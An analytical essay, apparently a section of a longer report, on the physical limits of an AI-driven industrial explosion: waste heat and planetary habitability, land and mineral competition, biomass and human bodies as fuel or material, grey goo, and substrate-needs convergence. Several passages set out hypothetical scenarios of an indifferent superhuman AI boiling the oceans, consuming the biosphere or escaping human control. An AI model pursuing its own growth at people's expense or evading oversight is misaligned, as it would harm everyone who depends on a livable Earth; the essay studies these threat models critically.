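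Growth on this scale needs a reason as well as a method. No household wants a hundred refrigerators, so it is fair to ask who would buy the output. At first the buyers would mostly be other factories. But if people own the machines, they will keep reinvesting only as long as they expect to want something from them later. Binder, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.)

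Human wants could therefore account for roughly the first tenfold increase. The next tenfold increase would need another cause, such as an arms race or machines that pursue their own goals. An arms race is easier to imagine, because if economies double every year, a country two years ahead has four times its rival's output.

### What the machines and people would compete for

The first shortages would be in machinery and construction. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machine tools and building workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive. Someone who wanted a house built would be competing for workers and steel with investors building robot factories.

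Raw materials would become harder to get as miners used up the best deposits, but Binder doesn't think this would stop growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its costs would have little effect on the whole economy. He estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Iron, which makes up most of the metal in machines, is plentiful, and so is aluminium, which can replace copper.

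The estimate becomes less reliable as the economy gets larger. Copper ore now contains about 0.5% copper, and Binder calculates that an economy ten times today's size would mine ore containing about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it from ordinary rock could take hundreds of times as much energy.

Cheap oil would run out much sooner, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Machines could switch to electricity but would lose some speed. Airlines and farmers who still depended on oil would also have to switch or pay far more. Similarly, a rise in copper prices could make house wiring unaffordable for poor families while hardly slowing a machine economy.

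Land might become the most serious overlap with human needs. Today's solar farms produce 10 watts per square metre, so producing 200 TW with them would take 20 million square kilometres, more than all the world's cropland. Binder's thin panels would produce about 40 watts per square metre and need a quarter of that area, much of which could be desert. But to produce 2,000 TW, even these panels would have to cover about a third of the Earth's land.

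### Who keeps people's share safe

Part 2 assumes that a planner chooses the fastest growth that never lets people's consumption fall below its present level. A real economy has no such planner, so people would keep that level of consumption only if they had the income to pay for it, owned the machines, or had a government that protected it. Binder warns that governments might become less willing to protect it, because a state with automated industry and weapons would no longer need its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers.

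If the same model is right, leaving people what they consume now would take a shrinking fraction of output. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If their consumption stayed constant while output grew a hundredfold, it would fall to less than 1% of the total, and an economy that doubled every year would grow by 1% in about five days. So the gain from taking people's food, fuel and electricity is greatest at the start, when machines are fewest and people still control most of the economy. Binder finds that tearing down existing buildings and equipment for parts would bring the first doubling forward by only a few months at most, although his calculation doesn't allow the planner to take anything that people need to maintain their present living standards.

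Land does not become cheaper in the same way, because a growing economy can make more steel but can't make the Earth larger. Once solar panels filled the deserts, machines would have more reason to use farmland. People could lose out even if no one planned to harm them, for example if each solar company outbid farmers for land.

Governments might restrict automated industry before it reached that stage. Binder thinks they would struggle to stop it, because the profits would be enormous and a country that refused automated industry would fall behind one that allowed it. The Texas pause gives some support to both views, since it delayed projects, but a developer turned away there can apply in another state. The early stages might be easier to control than Binder suggests, because they depend on advanced chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. That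 control would weaken once more countries could make chips themselves.

### Whether full automation will happen

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, put its contribution to US output at about 1% over ten years. Binder objects that such forecasts assume AI will stay roughly as capable as it was in 2023. In his view, anyone who forecasts slow growth is assuming that full automation won't happen. He accepts that it may not, but says this is a question about technology rather than economics.

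Binder's figures don't show how likely full automation is. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) argues that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about its probability. A few tasks that machines can't do would not necessarily prevent an explosion. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people who had done the other 19 could move to that one. A twentyfold increase is well past the point where machines would use more energy than people, but far below a hundredfold increase.

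The philosopher Magnus Vinding expects growth to stay slow. In *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, he suggests that people's expectations about AI may depend largely on which of two simple models of intelligence they favour. His evidence includes slowing progress in computer hardware. Silicon chips are approaching their limits, and he thinks the ultimate physical limits of computing are also not very far off. Another technology may replace silicon, but he doesn't think this is a strong reason to expect faster growth. World economic growth has also slowed, from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% now. If that trend continues, the economy could keep adding more output each year while its growth rate slowly declines.

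This record is a reason to doubt that full automation will come soon, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards, because no economy in that period could manufacture its own workers. Slower progress in chips would also make little difference to Binder's result, because data centres are only about 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy. Machine throughput could become very large without explosive growth. At 2025's growth rate of 1.7%, energy use would reach ten times today's level in about 137 years, although that would give people several generations to decide who gets the energy.

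## Waste heat: how much energy can be used on Earth while people live there

Almost all the energy the world uses will turn into heat, whether energy use reaches ten times today's level in a few years or in 137. Work done by a motor, light falling on a wall and current in a chip all end up as heat. Waste heat means all of this heat, including heat from energy that did something useful first. The Earth can lose it only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it is warmer.

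Machines could therefore make the planet too hot for people before fuel ran short. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years, while the fusion fuel in the oceans would last more than twice as long. Machines and people would both depend on how much heat the planet can shed at a temperature people can survive.

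### The heat balance

A warm surface gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Greenhouse gases send part of this heat back down, so only a fraction τ escapes. The temperature settles when the heat that escapes equals the heat that comes in:

τσT⁴ = F + Q

Here F is the sunlight the Earth absorbs and Q is waste heat, both in watts per square metre averaged over the whole globe. Sunlight averages 340 and the Earth reflects about 30% of it, so F is 238. Without waste heat, the average surface temperature is 288 K, or 15°C. Dividing the equation by the same equation with Q at zero removes τ and σ and leaves

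T = 288 × (1 + Q/F)^(1/4)

Temperature rises with the fourth root of the total heat. Doubling the total would raise Earth's temperature of 288 K by 19%, or 54 K, which nobody would survive.

If waste heat reached 1% of absorbed sunlight, Earth would warm by about 0.7 K, since the fourth root of 1.01 is about 1.0025 and 0.25% of 288 K is 0.7 K. Over the whole Earth, 1% of absorbed sunlight is about 1,200 TW, some sixty times what people use now. Energy use would have to double about six times to reach that level, which would take about six years if it doubled every year. If the first two doublings took six years in total and later ones 20 months each, it would take about thirteen years.

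The 1,200 TW comes to 2.4 watts per square metre. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, and the heat trapped by the greenhouse gases people have added at about 2.7. Waste heat therefore hardly matters to the climate now, but if it doubled six times, it would add nearly as much heat as those gases trap today.

The 0.7 K is probably too low for the long run, because warming causes further warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide, which traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, warms the planet by about 3 K. At that rate, 2.4 watts per square metre would cause about 1.8 K of warming.

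The ocean would delay the warming. If energy use doubled every year, a rough calculation for the top 100 metres of water suggests that only about a third of the 0.7 K would have appeared by the time use reached 1,200 TW. People relying on temperature measurements would therefore notice the problem late, while energy use was still doubling. But waste heat stops when the machines stop, unlike carbon dioxide, which traps heat for centuries after the fuel is burned.

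### Which energy sources add heat

Fossil fuels, fission and fusion all add heat, because they release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground or in atoms. A typical nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so for every 20 watts it delivers, 60 watts of heat enter the environment, 40 at the plant and 20 where the power is used. Solar collectors that beamed power down from space would also add heat, because they would bring in sunlight that now misses the Earth. They would add less per unit of electricity than a nuclear plant, because most of their losses would occur in orbit.

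Sunlight that falls on the ground warms the Earth whether or not anyone collects it, so a solar panel adds heat only if it is darker than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam show that perfectly black panels on a planet that reflects 30% of its sunlight would add heat equal to 30% of the power they captured. They call this a lower bound because it treats all the captured light as usable, while real panels turn only about a fifth of it into electricity.

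The difference matters most in bright deserts, where an automated economy would probably put most of its panels. Suppose the sand reflects 30% of the light and the panels reflect 10%. For every 100 watts of sunlight, the panels deliver 20 watts of electricity, and the desert absorbs 20 watts more than it would without them. For the same amount of electricity, they add roughly as much heat as beamed power would, and a third as much as a nuclear plant. Panels floating on a dark sea would add almost none. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, describe solar and wind power as thermodynamically safe for computing, which is fair for wind turbines but too simple for solar panels in a bright desert.

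Solar power on the ground is also limited. Perfectly black panels covering the entire Earth would capture about 170,000 TW before conversion losses and, according to the simple balance, warm the planet by 27 K. To use more power than that, a civilization would have to burn fuel or bring in energy from space.

### How long growth could continue

The astrophysicists Balbi and Lingam asked how long a planet stays habitable if its inhabitants keep using more energy. They use the balance above and assume that waste heat is about equal to energy use, that sunlight and the atmosphere don't change, and that energy use grows exponentially. They count time from around 1800, when people used about 0.7 TW.

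They consider two main danger points. The first is a rapid warming of about 6 K, which is enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity in one set of ecological models where species depend on one another. The second is an average surface temperature of about 330 K, some 42 K above today's, at which large amounts of water vapour reach the upper atmosphere and escape into space, so the planet gradually loses its oceans. They also cite research that found heat stress across many species at 10 K of warming and large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals at 12 K.

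The table applies the balance to each of these temperatures, starting from today's 19 TW and leaving out feedbacks.

| Warming | Expected effect | Waste heat (TW) | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 1.7% growth | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 K | Nearly as strong as today's greenhouse effect from human emissions | 1,200 | 60 | 250 | 6 |
| 6 K | Possible collapse of biodiversity | 10,400 | 550 | 370 | 9 |
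| 12 K | Large areas too hot for people | 21,500 | 1,100 | 420 | 10 |
| 42 K | Gradual loss of the oceans | 88,000 | 4,600 | 500 | 12 |
| 85 K | Surface at boiling point | 220,000 | 12,000 | 560 | 14 |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that if energy use grew by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would become dangerously hot within roughly 1,000 years. By their method, the 6 K threshold comes about 970 years after 1800 at 1% growth and about 330 years after 1800 at 3%. The result hardly depends on details such as how much waste heat engineers can avoid. Cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay each threshold by about 230 years at 1% growth, but by little more than three years if energy use doubled every year.

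The real limits are probably lower than the table suggests, since the model holds the atmosphere constant. In some climate simulations, Earth loses its oceans with only about 10% more sunlight than it receives now. The equivalent amount of waste heat is about 12,000 TW, a seventh of the figure in the table.

The same paper puts the limit for a civilization confined to one planet at about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale. This seems to be an error. A rating of 0.9 means using 1,000 TW, which would warm the Earth by only 0.6 K according to the paper's own heat balance. The formula gives about 1.2 if the limits on sunlight are entered in watts per square metre, and about 0.85 to 0.9 if they are left as multiples of the sunlight the Earth receives. The paper's temperature calculation doesn't depend on the Kardashev rating.

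### The claim of 67 years to boiling

Nachtrieb and Smith, of MIT's business school and the rocket company Blue Origin, ask when growing energy demand would reach each of five physical limits. The time to each limit is k/r, where r is the growth rate. For most of the limits, k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which demand must grow. For boiling, k is 10, so demand must grow 22,000-fold.

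| Limit | Years at 1% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel on Earth runs out, including deuterium (a form of hydrogen) for fusion | 1,930 | 147 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 373 K, the "Kelvin Limit" | 1,000 | 67 |
| Demand equals all the sunlight reaching the Earth | 910 | 61 |
| Demand equals the Sun's whole output | 3,060 | 204 |
| Growth requires expanding to new stars faster than light | 4,360 | 237 |

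The 67-year estimate depends on two doubtful inputs. One is the starting temperature, which the paper doesn't state. A k of 10 implies about 255 K (−18°C), the temperature Earth would have without greenhouse gases. Starting from the actual 288 K shortens the time to about 62 years.

The growth rate matters much more. Data centres' electricity use has grown by about 15% a year, but the calculation applies that rate to all human energy use, 633 exajoules a year. Data centres used only about 1.5 exajoules in 2024. Starting from that amount, 15% annual growth would reach the same limit 40 years later, after about 102 years, or 107 with the paper's starting temperature. Counting only AI-focused centres would add about ten more years.

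Nachtrieb and Smith do separate the two kinds of demand, simulating 15% growth for AI and 2% for everything else. In their simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and fusion supplies the rest of the energy until the deuterium runs out in 2200. But the simulation leaves out the climate. At those growth rates, the surface would reach the boiling point of water about seventy years before the deuterium ran out.

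David Rosenthal points out in *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached 373 K. At 15% growth, it would cross the 6 K warming threshold about 20 years before boiling. Correcting the starting point delays the danger by decades, but using this more relevant temperature offsets part of that delay.

Neither correction shows that data centres will grow at 15% a year for a century, which would make them several million times larger. In *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy (2022) did a similar calculation for the whole economy and found that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, waste heat would boil the Earth's surface in just over 400 years. He offered this as proof that such growth can't last. He thinks energy use will stop growing long before waste heat becomes a serious concern, because population growth will end, fossil fuels will run short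 and the growth rate has already been falling for fifty years.

These are good reasons to expect a human economy to stop in time, but they apply less well to an automated economy, which could manufacture its own workers and run on sunlight or fusion. If such an economy doubled every 20 months, it could reach the limit in 14 doublings, or about 23 years, much sooner than data centres growing at 15% a year. Whether waste heat becomes a danger this century therefore depends mostly on whether full automation happens, and recent growth in data centres is weak evidence of whether it will.

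### Power plants that boil the oceans

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe an extreme case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A superhuman AI keeps building and running power plants until their heat boils the oceans, and people die as a side effect. The AI doesn't need to want anything that people own. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, argues that people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how events would unfold, and they say in *Resources for Part II* that the book's longer extinction story isn't a prediction.

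Seawater contains enough fuel for it. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in seawater could release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. Heating all the oceans to boiling point and turning them to steam would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, less than 1/4,000 of that amount.

But boiling the oceans would be slow. At 220,000 TW, the power that would eventually bring the surface to 373 K, heating all the water to boiling point would take nearly 80 years, even if none of the added heat escaped into space. Evaporating it would then take more than another 400 years. To boil the oceans away in ten years, the AI would need about 12 million TW, roughly 600,000 times what people use now. People would die long before the oceans boiled, because the air and the surface water would warm first.

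This is physically possible, but it is less clear why an AI would do it. An industry able to produce millions of terawatts could probably also build in space, where its heat would do the Earth no harm. Staying on the planet would mainly save time. If moving delayed the AI's growth by a few months, an AI that cared even slightly about people might accept the delay to spare them. An AI in an arms race might not, and an AI that gave people no weight would have no reason to.

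### What people, crops and machines can tolerate

A hotter planet would harm people well before it harmed machines much. The human body stays near 37°C by sweating, which works only if the sweat evaporates. The wet-bulb temperature, measured with a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, is the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool a surface. Above a wet-bulb temperature of about 35°C, even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours. Wet-bulb temperatures that high almost never occur today, but with 12 K of warming they would occur regularly across large parts of the world.

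Crops would suffer sooner. Maize yields begin to fall when daytime temperatures pass about 30°C, and rice often fails to form grain if it flowers at much above 35°C. People could stay in air-conditioned buildings, but they couldn't grow most of the world's crops indoors. Farmers could shift some crops towards the poles, where there is less sunlight and often poorer soil.

Machines also need cooling. Chips slow down and fail more often above certain temperatures, and operators must shut everything down if the cooling stops (Chamayou, 2026). But many processors can run at 85°C or more, and some liquid-cooled systems can use cooling water at 45°C, well above body temperature.

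Warming of 12 K would make a machine civilization's chips harder to cool and its power sources slightly less efficient. A chip at 85°C is 58 degrees hotter than outside air at 27°C, but only 46 degrees hotter than air at 39°C, so its cooling system would have to remove about a quarter more heat per degree of difference. Solar panels lose around 0.4% of their output per degree, so they would lose about 5%. Power stations that run on heat would also lose a little. The maximum efficiency of a heat engine is 1 − T_C/T_H, where T_H is the temperature of its heat source and T_C that of its surroundings. With steam at 850 K, warming the surroundings from 300 K to 312 K lowers this maximum from 65% to 63%.

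Computing would need slightly more energy at a higher temperature. The Landauer limit is the least energy that must become heat when a computer erases one bit. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, so a 12 K rise would increase it by about 4%. Today's chips use far more than this minimum, so for now the increase would hardly matter.

Together these losses might reduce machines' output by a tenth, while doubling their power supply again would double it. A machine civilization that cared only about output would therefore keep growing past the point at which large areas became deadly for people. It would have stronger reasons to stop at 42 K of warming, because the same chip would then be only 16 degrees hotter than the outside air, and the oceans that cooled the civilization's power stations would be disappearing. Machines designed for heat could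 tolerate more warming, since some electronics already work at several hundred degrees.

Energy use might keep growing even after the heat began to harm the machines. If thousands of companies or AI systems ran their own power plants, each would get all the output of any plant it added but only a tiny share of the harm from the warming. A single AI in control of everything would consider all the harm to machines, but it would protect people only if its goals or its rulers required it to.

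### Ways to avoid the heat

Greater efficiency might not lower total heat, because of the rebound effect. Many machines have little room to improve. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. Computing has much more room, so if governments capped waste heat, AIs could still compute more each year by using less energy per operation.

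Zhu and Zhu suggest that AI could offset its own heat by reducing waste in the human economy, for example by choosing better routes for ships. They imagine one joule of computing saving ten joules elsewhere. That might work at today's scale, but the savings can't exceed the 19 TW that people use, which is less than 2% of the 1,200 TW that would warm the planet by 0.7 K.

A sunshade could cancel the warming by blocking as much sunlight as machines add in heat. To offset 1,200 TW, it would have to block 1% of the sunlight. It would need an area of about 1.5 million square kilometres, nearly the size of Mongolia, if it were placed 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where the gravity of the Sun and the Earth would let it keep pace with the planet. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere would block as much sunlight for less money, but someone would have to replace them constantly, and the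 full warming would return within a few years if the replacement stopped.

Shading works well for small amounts of waste heat, but offsetting large amounts would require blocking a lot of sunlight. Offsetting 10,400 TW would mean blocking almost 9% of it, which would reduce harvests and the output of solar farms. Offsetting 88,000 TW would mean blocking more than 70%, leaving the world too dark for most farming. At about 121,000 TW of waste heat, the Earth could stay at its present temperature only if it absorbed no sunlight at all.

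Moving industry into space stops it from heating the Earth, provided that it doesn't beam much of its power back. Balbi and Lingam see this as the way for a civilization to keep growing without ruining its home planet, and otherwise expect the civilization to slow down or die out. They also warn that growth on the planet might become unsustainable before the move succeeded. An automated economy that doubled its power use every year would have about three years to move its new factories into space as it grew from 1,200 TW to 10,400 TW.

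A legal limit on waste heat could prevent that race. Inspectors could check compliance fairly easily, since a power plant has to release its heat somewhere and satellites can detect it in infrared. The countries with the fastest-growing machine industries would have to agree to the limit while the warming was still too small to notice.

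## Living things as fuel and raw material, and machines' need for a different environment

Heat harms people whether or not machines have any use for them. Yudkowsky has remarked that an AI could use people's atoms for something else, in which case machines' needs would conflict with people's more directly, because living matter would itself be the resource. How much reason machines would have to use it depends on how much energy and material living things contain, and on what machines could get elsewhere for the same effort.

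### Living matter as fuel

Living things on land weigh about 10 kilograms per square metre and hold about 10 million joules of chemical energy per kilogram, according to nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). That is about 100 million joules per square metre. Sunlight delivers at most about 10 million joules of visible light to the same area each day, so burning everything alive on land would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunshine.

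Over all the world's land, that comes to about 1.5 × 10²² joules. More recent inventories, which find about 450 billion tonnes of carbon in plants, give nearly the same total. This equals 25 years of the world's energy supply at today's rate, so it would be a very large store of fuel for a machine industry the size of today's economy. An economy using 2,000 TW would use it up in three months. Sunlight delivers as much energy to the whole Earth in about a day.

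Machines would get more energy from solar panels on forest land than from burning the forest. If a power station burned the forest and turned 40% of its energy into electricity, a solar farm on the cleared ground would match that output in less than seven weeks. In ten years it would produce about 80 times as much. Plants are much less efficient than solar panels at capturing sunlight. Freitas estimates that about 140 TW goes into plant growth, roughly 0.1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

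Human bodies hold very little energy. A 60-kilogram body contains about 6 × 10⁸ joules, about the same as 18 litres of petrol. Eight billion bodies contain about 5 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is less than three days of the world's energy supply and equal to the energy the Earth absorbs from sunlight in 40 seconds.

### Why a small gain might still matter

Soares argues that such comparisons don't show that an AI indifferent to life would leave it alone. The AI wouldn't have to choose between the Sun and the forests, because it could use both. He thinks the relevant test is whether living matter yields more energy than it takes to collect. Wood clearly does, which is why people have long burned it for fuel.

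Soares argues that an AI could use the extra energy to think faster, design better technology or launch its first spacecraft sooner. An early start matters to an AI that wants to use the whole universe, because the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies permanently out of reach. By waiting a year, it might lose about a billionth of everything it could ever reach, which could still amount to whole galaxies.

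The argument assumes that a shortage of fuel slows the AI down. In Binder's model of an automated economy, the tightest limit is the time it takes to build power plants. Burning forests would require harvesters, boilers and turbines, which would compete with solar panels for the same factories. Coal is also a better fuel. By Freitas's figures for the carbon in coal, the world's coal holds some 20 to 40 times as much energy as everything alive on land, and much of it lies in thick seams. An AI in a hurry would probably burn coal first, which would still be bad for people because it would greatly change the climate.

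### Human bodies as raw material

A human body is about 23% carbon by weight. All human bodies together contain about 110 million tonnes of it, and burning fossil fuels releases that much carbon into the air every four days. The table compares the carbon in human bodies with Freitas's estimates for other sources.

| Where the carbon is | Amount (kg) | Multiple of the carbon in human bodies |
|---|---|---|
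| Human bodies | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| All living things | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 10,000 |
| Coal | 1–2 × 10¹⁶ | 90,000–180,000 |
| Dissolved in the sea | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 350,000 |
| Rock, mostly carbonates | about 10¹⁹ | 90 million |

Recent inventories would halve the figure for living things, which makes no difference to the comparison.

Today's machines consist mostly of metal, plastic and silicon, and bodies are a poor source of metal. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust but about one part in ten million of a human body. A person contains about four grams of iron, and the world's steelworks produce as much iron in about ten minutes as all living people contain.

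Freitas considered machines built mainly of carbon. Living matter would be a richer source of carbon for them than ordinary rock, which is 0.03% carbon. The carbon in air, seawater and limestone is bound to oxygen, and turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram. Living matter also supplies some of the energy needed to process its carbon. But a square metre of today's solar farms produces 33 megajoules in about five weeks, so machines with plenty of sunlight could do without the energy from living matter.

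Alexey Turchin, who studies risks to human survival, has estimated what human atoms would be worth to an AI that wanted only matter. He assumes that the AI can turn any material into whatever it needs and that it values every kilogram in the Solar System's planets equally. Human bodies weigh about 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms and the planets about 2.6 × 10²⁷, so the bodies equal two parts in 10¹⁶ of the planets' mass. Keeping everyone alive on space stations weighing 1,000 times as much as the people in them would take two parts in 10¹³. If the AI needed about 30 years to turn the planets into spacecraft, giving up that much matter would delay it by 0.2 milliseconds. Turchin adds that even such a delay might put more than 1,000 of some 10²⁴ stars out of its reach.

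His estimate shows that an AI would lose very little by not using the atoms in people, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the AI would leave people the Earth. The Earth makes up 0.2% of the planets' mass, about ten trillion times the share in human bodies. Most of the remaining mass is hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn. The Earth contains about half of the rock and metal in the four inner planets.

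Turchin accepts that an AI just starting out might value living matter more, because the Earth's surface would be its most convenient source of material. But it would also find rock, scrap metal and mine waste there, which can't flee or resist. For work in space, using asteroids would take much less energy. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, about six times what a kilogram of living matter yields as fuel. The Earth's main advantage is its ores, which water and living things have concentrated over billions of years. Turchin guesses that using only asteroids and other planets would slow an AI by about a year, give or take a factor of ten.

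### Freitas on machines that eat the living world

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned of tiny machines that could copy themselves from natural materials and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario later called "grey goo". Freitas's 2000 study was an early attempt to work out how fast this could happen. It is speculative, since no one has built such a machine.

Freitas found several limits on how fast such machines could spread and copy themselves. Machines that drifted on the wind would take about a month to spread around the world from one place, although starting in many places would remove that limit. They would also run short of some elements, and in the designs he examined, sulphur was the scarcest relative to need. Waiting for it could slow copying by up to 41 times. If the machines consumed living things slowly enough, at somewhere between 0.4% and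 10% a year, new growth could replace what they took.

Heat was a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machine would release about 100 megajoules. Each doubling would process as much material as all the earlier ones combined, so the last few would release nearly all the heat. Unless those doublings slowed down, the machines would boil the water or burn the plants they were feeding on. Freitas calculated that converting the living world with no more than 4°C of warming would take about 20 months. If the surface could warm to 27°C, it would take about seven months.

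Greenhouse gases, which Freitas left out of his main calculation, would slow the Earth's loss of heat and lengthen these times by about 40%. But he also seems to have overstated the heat. He multiplied the 100 megajoules by the weight of all living matter, although by his own account less than a quarter of it would become machines, and only half of those machines would form in the last doubling. If the leftover matter released little heat, correcting for both the greenhouse gases and the overstatement would reduce 20 months to about three.

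Readers at the time objected to other assumptions. Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that the machines in the main scenario waste more energy than plants do, and that releasing 10 megajoules per kilogram would cut the time from seven months to three weeks. He also asked why the machines would spend 20 months avoiding notice, since people would see the destruction long before they measured the warming. Peter McCluskey (2000) noted on a mailing list that living things die well before all their matter has been converted. A limit based on converting everything therefore understates how fast the damage could spread.

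They disagreed most about defence. Freitas thought that early detection would leave enough time to respond, and Robert Bradbury (2000) supported him, arguing that existing infrared sensors could find very small hot spots. Finney replied that finding the machines would not by itself stop them. Among other defences, Freitas proposed a fleet of microscopic robots that would inspect the cells of every plant and animal on Earth about once a year. Finney considered this far more advanced than the machines it was supposed to stop, and Yudkowsky agreed. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Ralph Merkle still held that defences should be feasible, but said they would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

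Drexler also changed his emphasis. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) describes a paper in which he and Chris Phoenix argue that machines that don't copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to make things from molecules. According to University of Toronto Magazine's account of the paper, natural chemicals are also too varied for one machine to feed on everything, since a dandelion and a lion, for example, have very different chemistry.

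These replies give good reason to think an accident is unlikely, because no manufacturer would need a machine that could consume a forest. They give less reason to rule out someone building one deliberately. The heat limit would still apply, because any industry that converted much of the living world into other things within months, whether with microscopic machines or ordinary factories, would noticeably warm the planet.

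### Machinery that changes its surroundings

People need a warm, wet planet with plenty of oxygen. Chip factories need furnaces, corrosive gases and very dry, clean air in parts of their production lines, and finished chips run best when cool. Remmelt Ellen and the philosopher Forrest Landry argue that this difference would eventually kill people even if the first AIs were friendly. Their theory is called substrate needs convergence, where "substrate" means the physical material a system runs on.

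A machine civilization would affect its surroundings in many ways that nobody designed. Some of those effects, such as drier air around a factory, help the machinery last or spread. As in natural selection, machinery with these effects becomes more common, so the environment gradually shifts towards what hardware needs. No AI has to plan or even notice the change. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the process ends with an Earth uninhabitable for biological life, and the only safe course is not to build such a system.

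In *The Control Problem*, Remmelt Ellen (2023) claims that no method of control can safely contain these effects once learning machinery can sustain itself. Others think the argument is worth examining but have not accepted it. The summary *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* takes no position on whether it is true, although its writer had become less sceptical of it.

Chemistry gives some reason to doubt that machines would change the atmosphere. Machines that need dry or oxygen-free air can have it indoors, and sealing a building is much easier than changing an atmosphere. The air contains about 10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen. Burning all the world's coal would use up 2% to 5% of it, and burning all living things would use less than 1%. If photosynthesis stopped, rocks would take millions of years to absorb the rest. Making metals might add oxygen, because most iron and aluminium ores are oxides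 and an all-electric smelter could release that oxygen.

Machines also benefit from some of the conditions that people need. Chip factories wash wafers with large amounts of very pure water, and air and water carry heat away from computers. Machines probably wouldn't need a planet that is hostile to people, but the more serious danger is that they could do without a livable one. For example, a factory's waste might poison a river even though the machines running the factory had no use for the poison. If a treatment plant supplied the factory's clean water, those machines might have no reason to stop the pollution.

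Selection could still favour such a factory, because machine-run companies that didn't pay for filters could grow faster than those that did. A single AI that controlled all the factories could prevent this by checking every new machine against an approved design. Ellen answers that no controller can track all the physical effects of a changing system. That is probably true, but a controller wouldn't have to. It could measure the conditions people depend on, such as temperature, oxygen and common poisons, and correct whatever disturbed them, though it would be harder to ensure that the controller kept this goal.

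### The rise of oxygen

About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from cyanobacteria began to build up in the Earth's atmosphere. These microbes make their food from sunlight, water and carbon dioxide and release oxygen as waste. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive and probably killed large numbers of them, although the evidence is indirect because microbes leave few fossils. Some people who discuss Ellen and Landry's theory see machines as a similar change, in which a new ecology of factories displaces the existing one.

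The comparison with cyanobacteria supports the idea that a successful newcomer can ruin conditions for others without competing for their food or attacking them. It gives less support to the claim that machinery would reshape the planet to suit its own needs, because cyanobacteria didn't need oxygen in the air and had to evolve defences against it themselves. The oxygen was a pollutant that other organisms later evolved to use.

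The older forms of life could also retreat to places without oxygen, and microbes that can't tolerate it still live in mud, deep rock and the guts of animals. People have no such refuge, because they need food that grows at the surface. On the other hand, the oxygen built up over many millions of years, and nothing alive then could measure it. People can detect a change in the air within months and shut down its source, as long as they still have the power to do so.

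Oxygen also led to an important partnership between two organisms. A cell that may have lived without oxygen took in a bacterium that could use it, and the bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria that power human cells. Critics of Ellen and Landry suggest that people and machines might form a similar partnership. Ellen replies that the cell and the bacterium were both living things with something to offer, whereas machines would do every job better than people and would gain nothing by keeping them alive.

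### Could machines stay away from the Earth?

Another reply is that if machines prefer a place without oxygen or moisture, they could live on the Moon or the asteroids. Ellen objects that a population of machines can't decide to leave, any more than an invasive species in Australia can agree to move to another island. Some machines would stay because the Earth already had factories, and those that stayed would multiply.

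*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* argues that a barrier between machines and living things would have to be perfect forever, because a single small gap could let through machines that copied themselves until they had consumed everything alive. But conservationists in New Zealand keep rats off islands without a perfect barrier. Rats sometimes swim across or arrive by boat, and wardens trap them before they can spread.

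Whether this would work against machines depends on how fast they multiply. If inspectors checked every month, factories that doubled in number every year would grow by only 6% between visits. Freitas's imagined machines could double in 100 seconds, so if heat and materials didn't limit them, one could become a billion in less than an hour. The guards would probably have to be machines too, so people would depend on them staying loyal.

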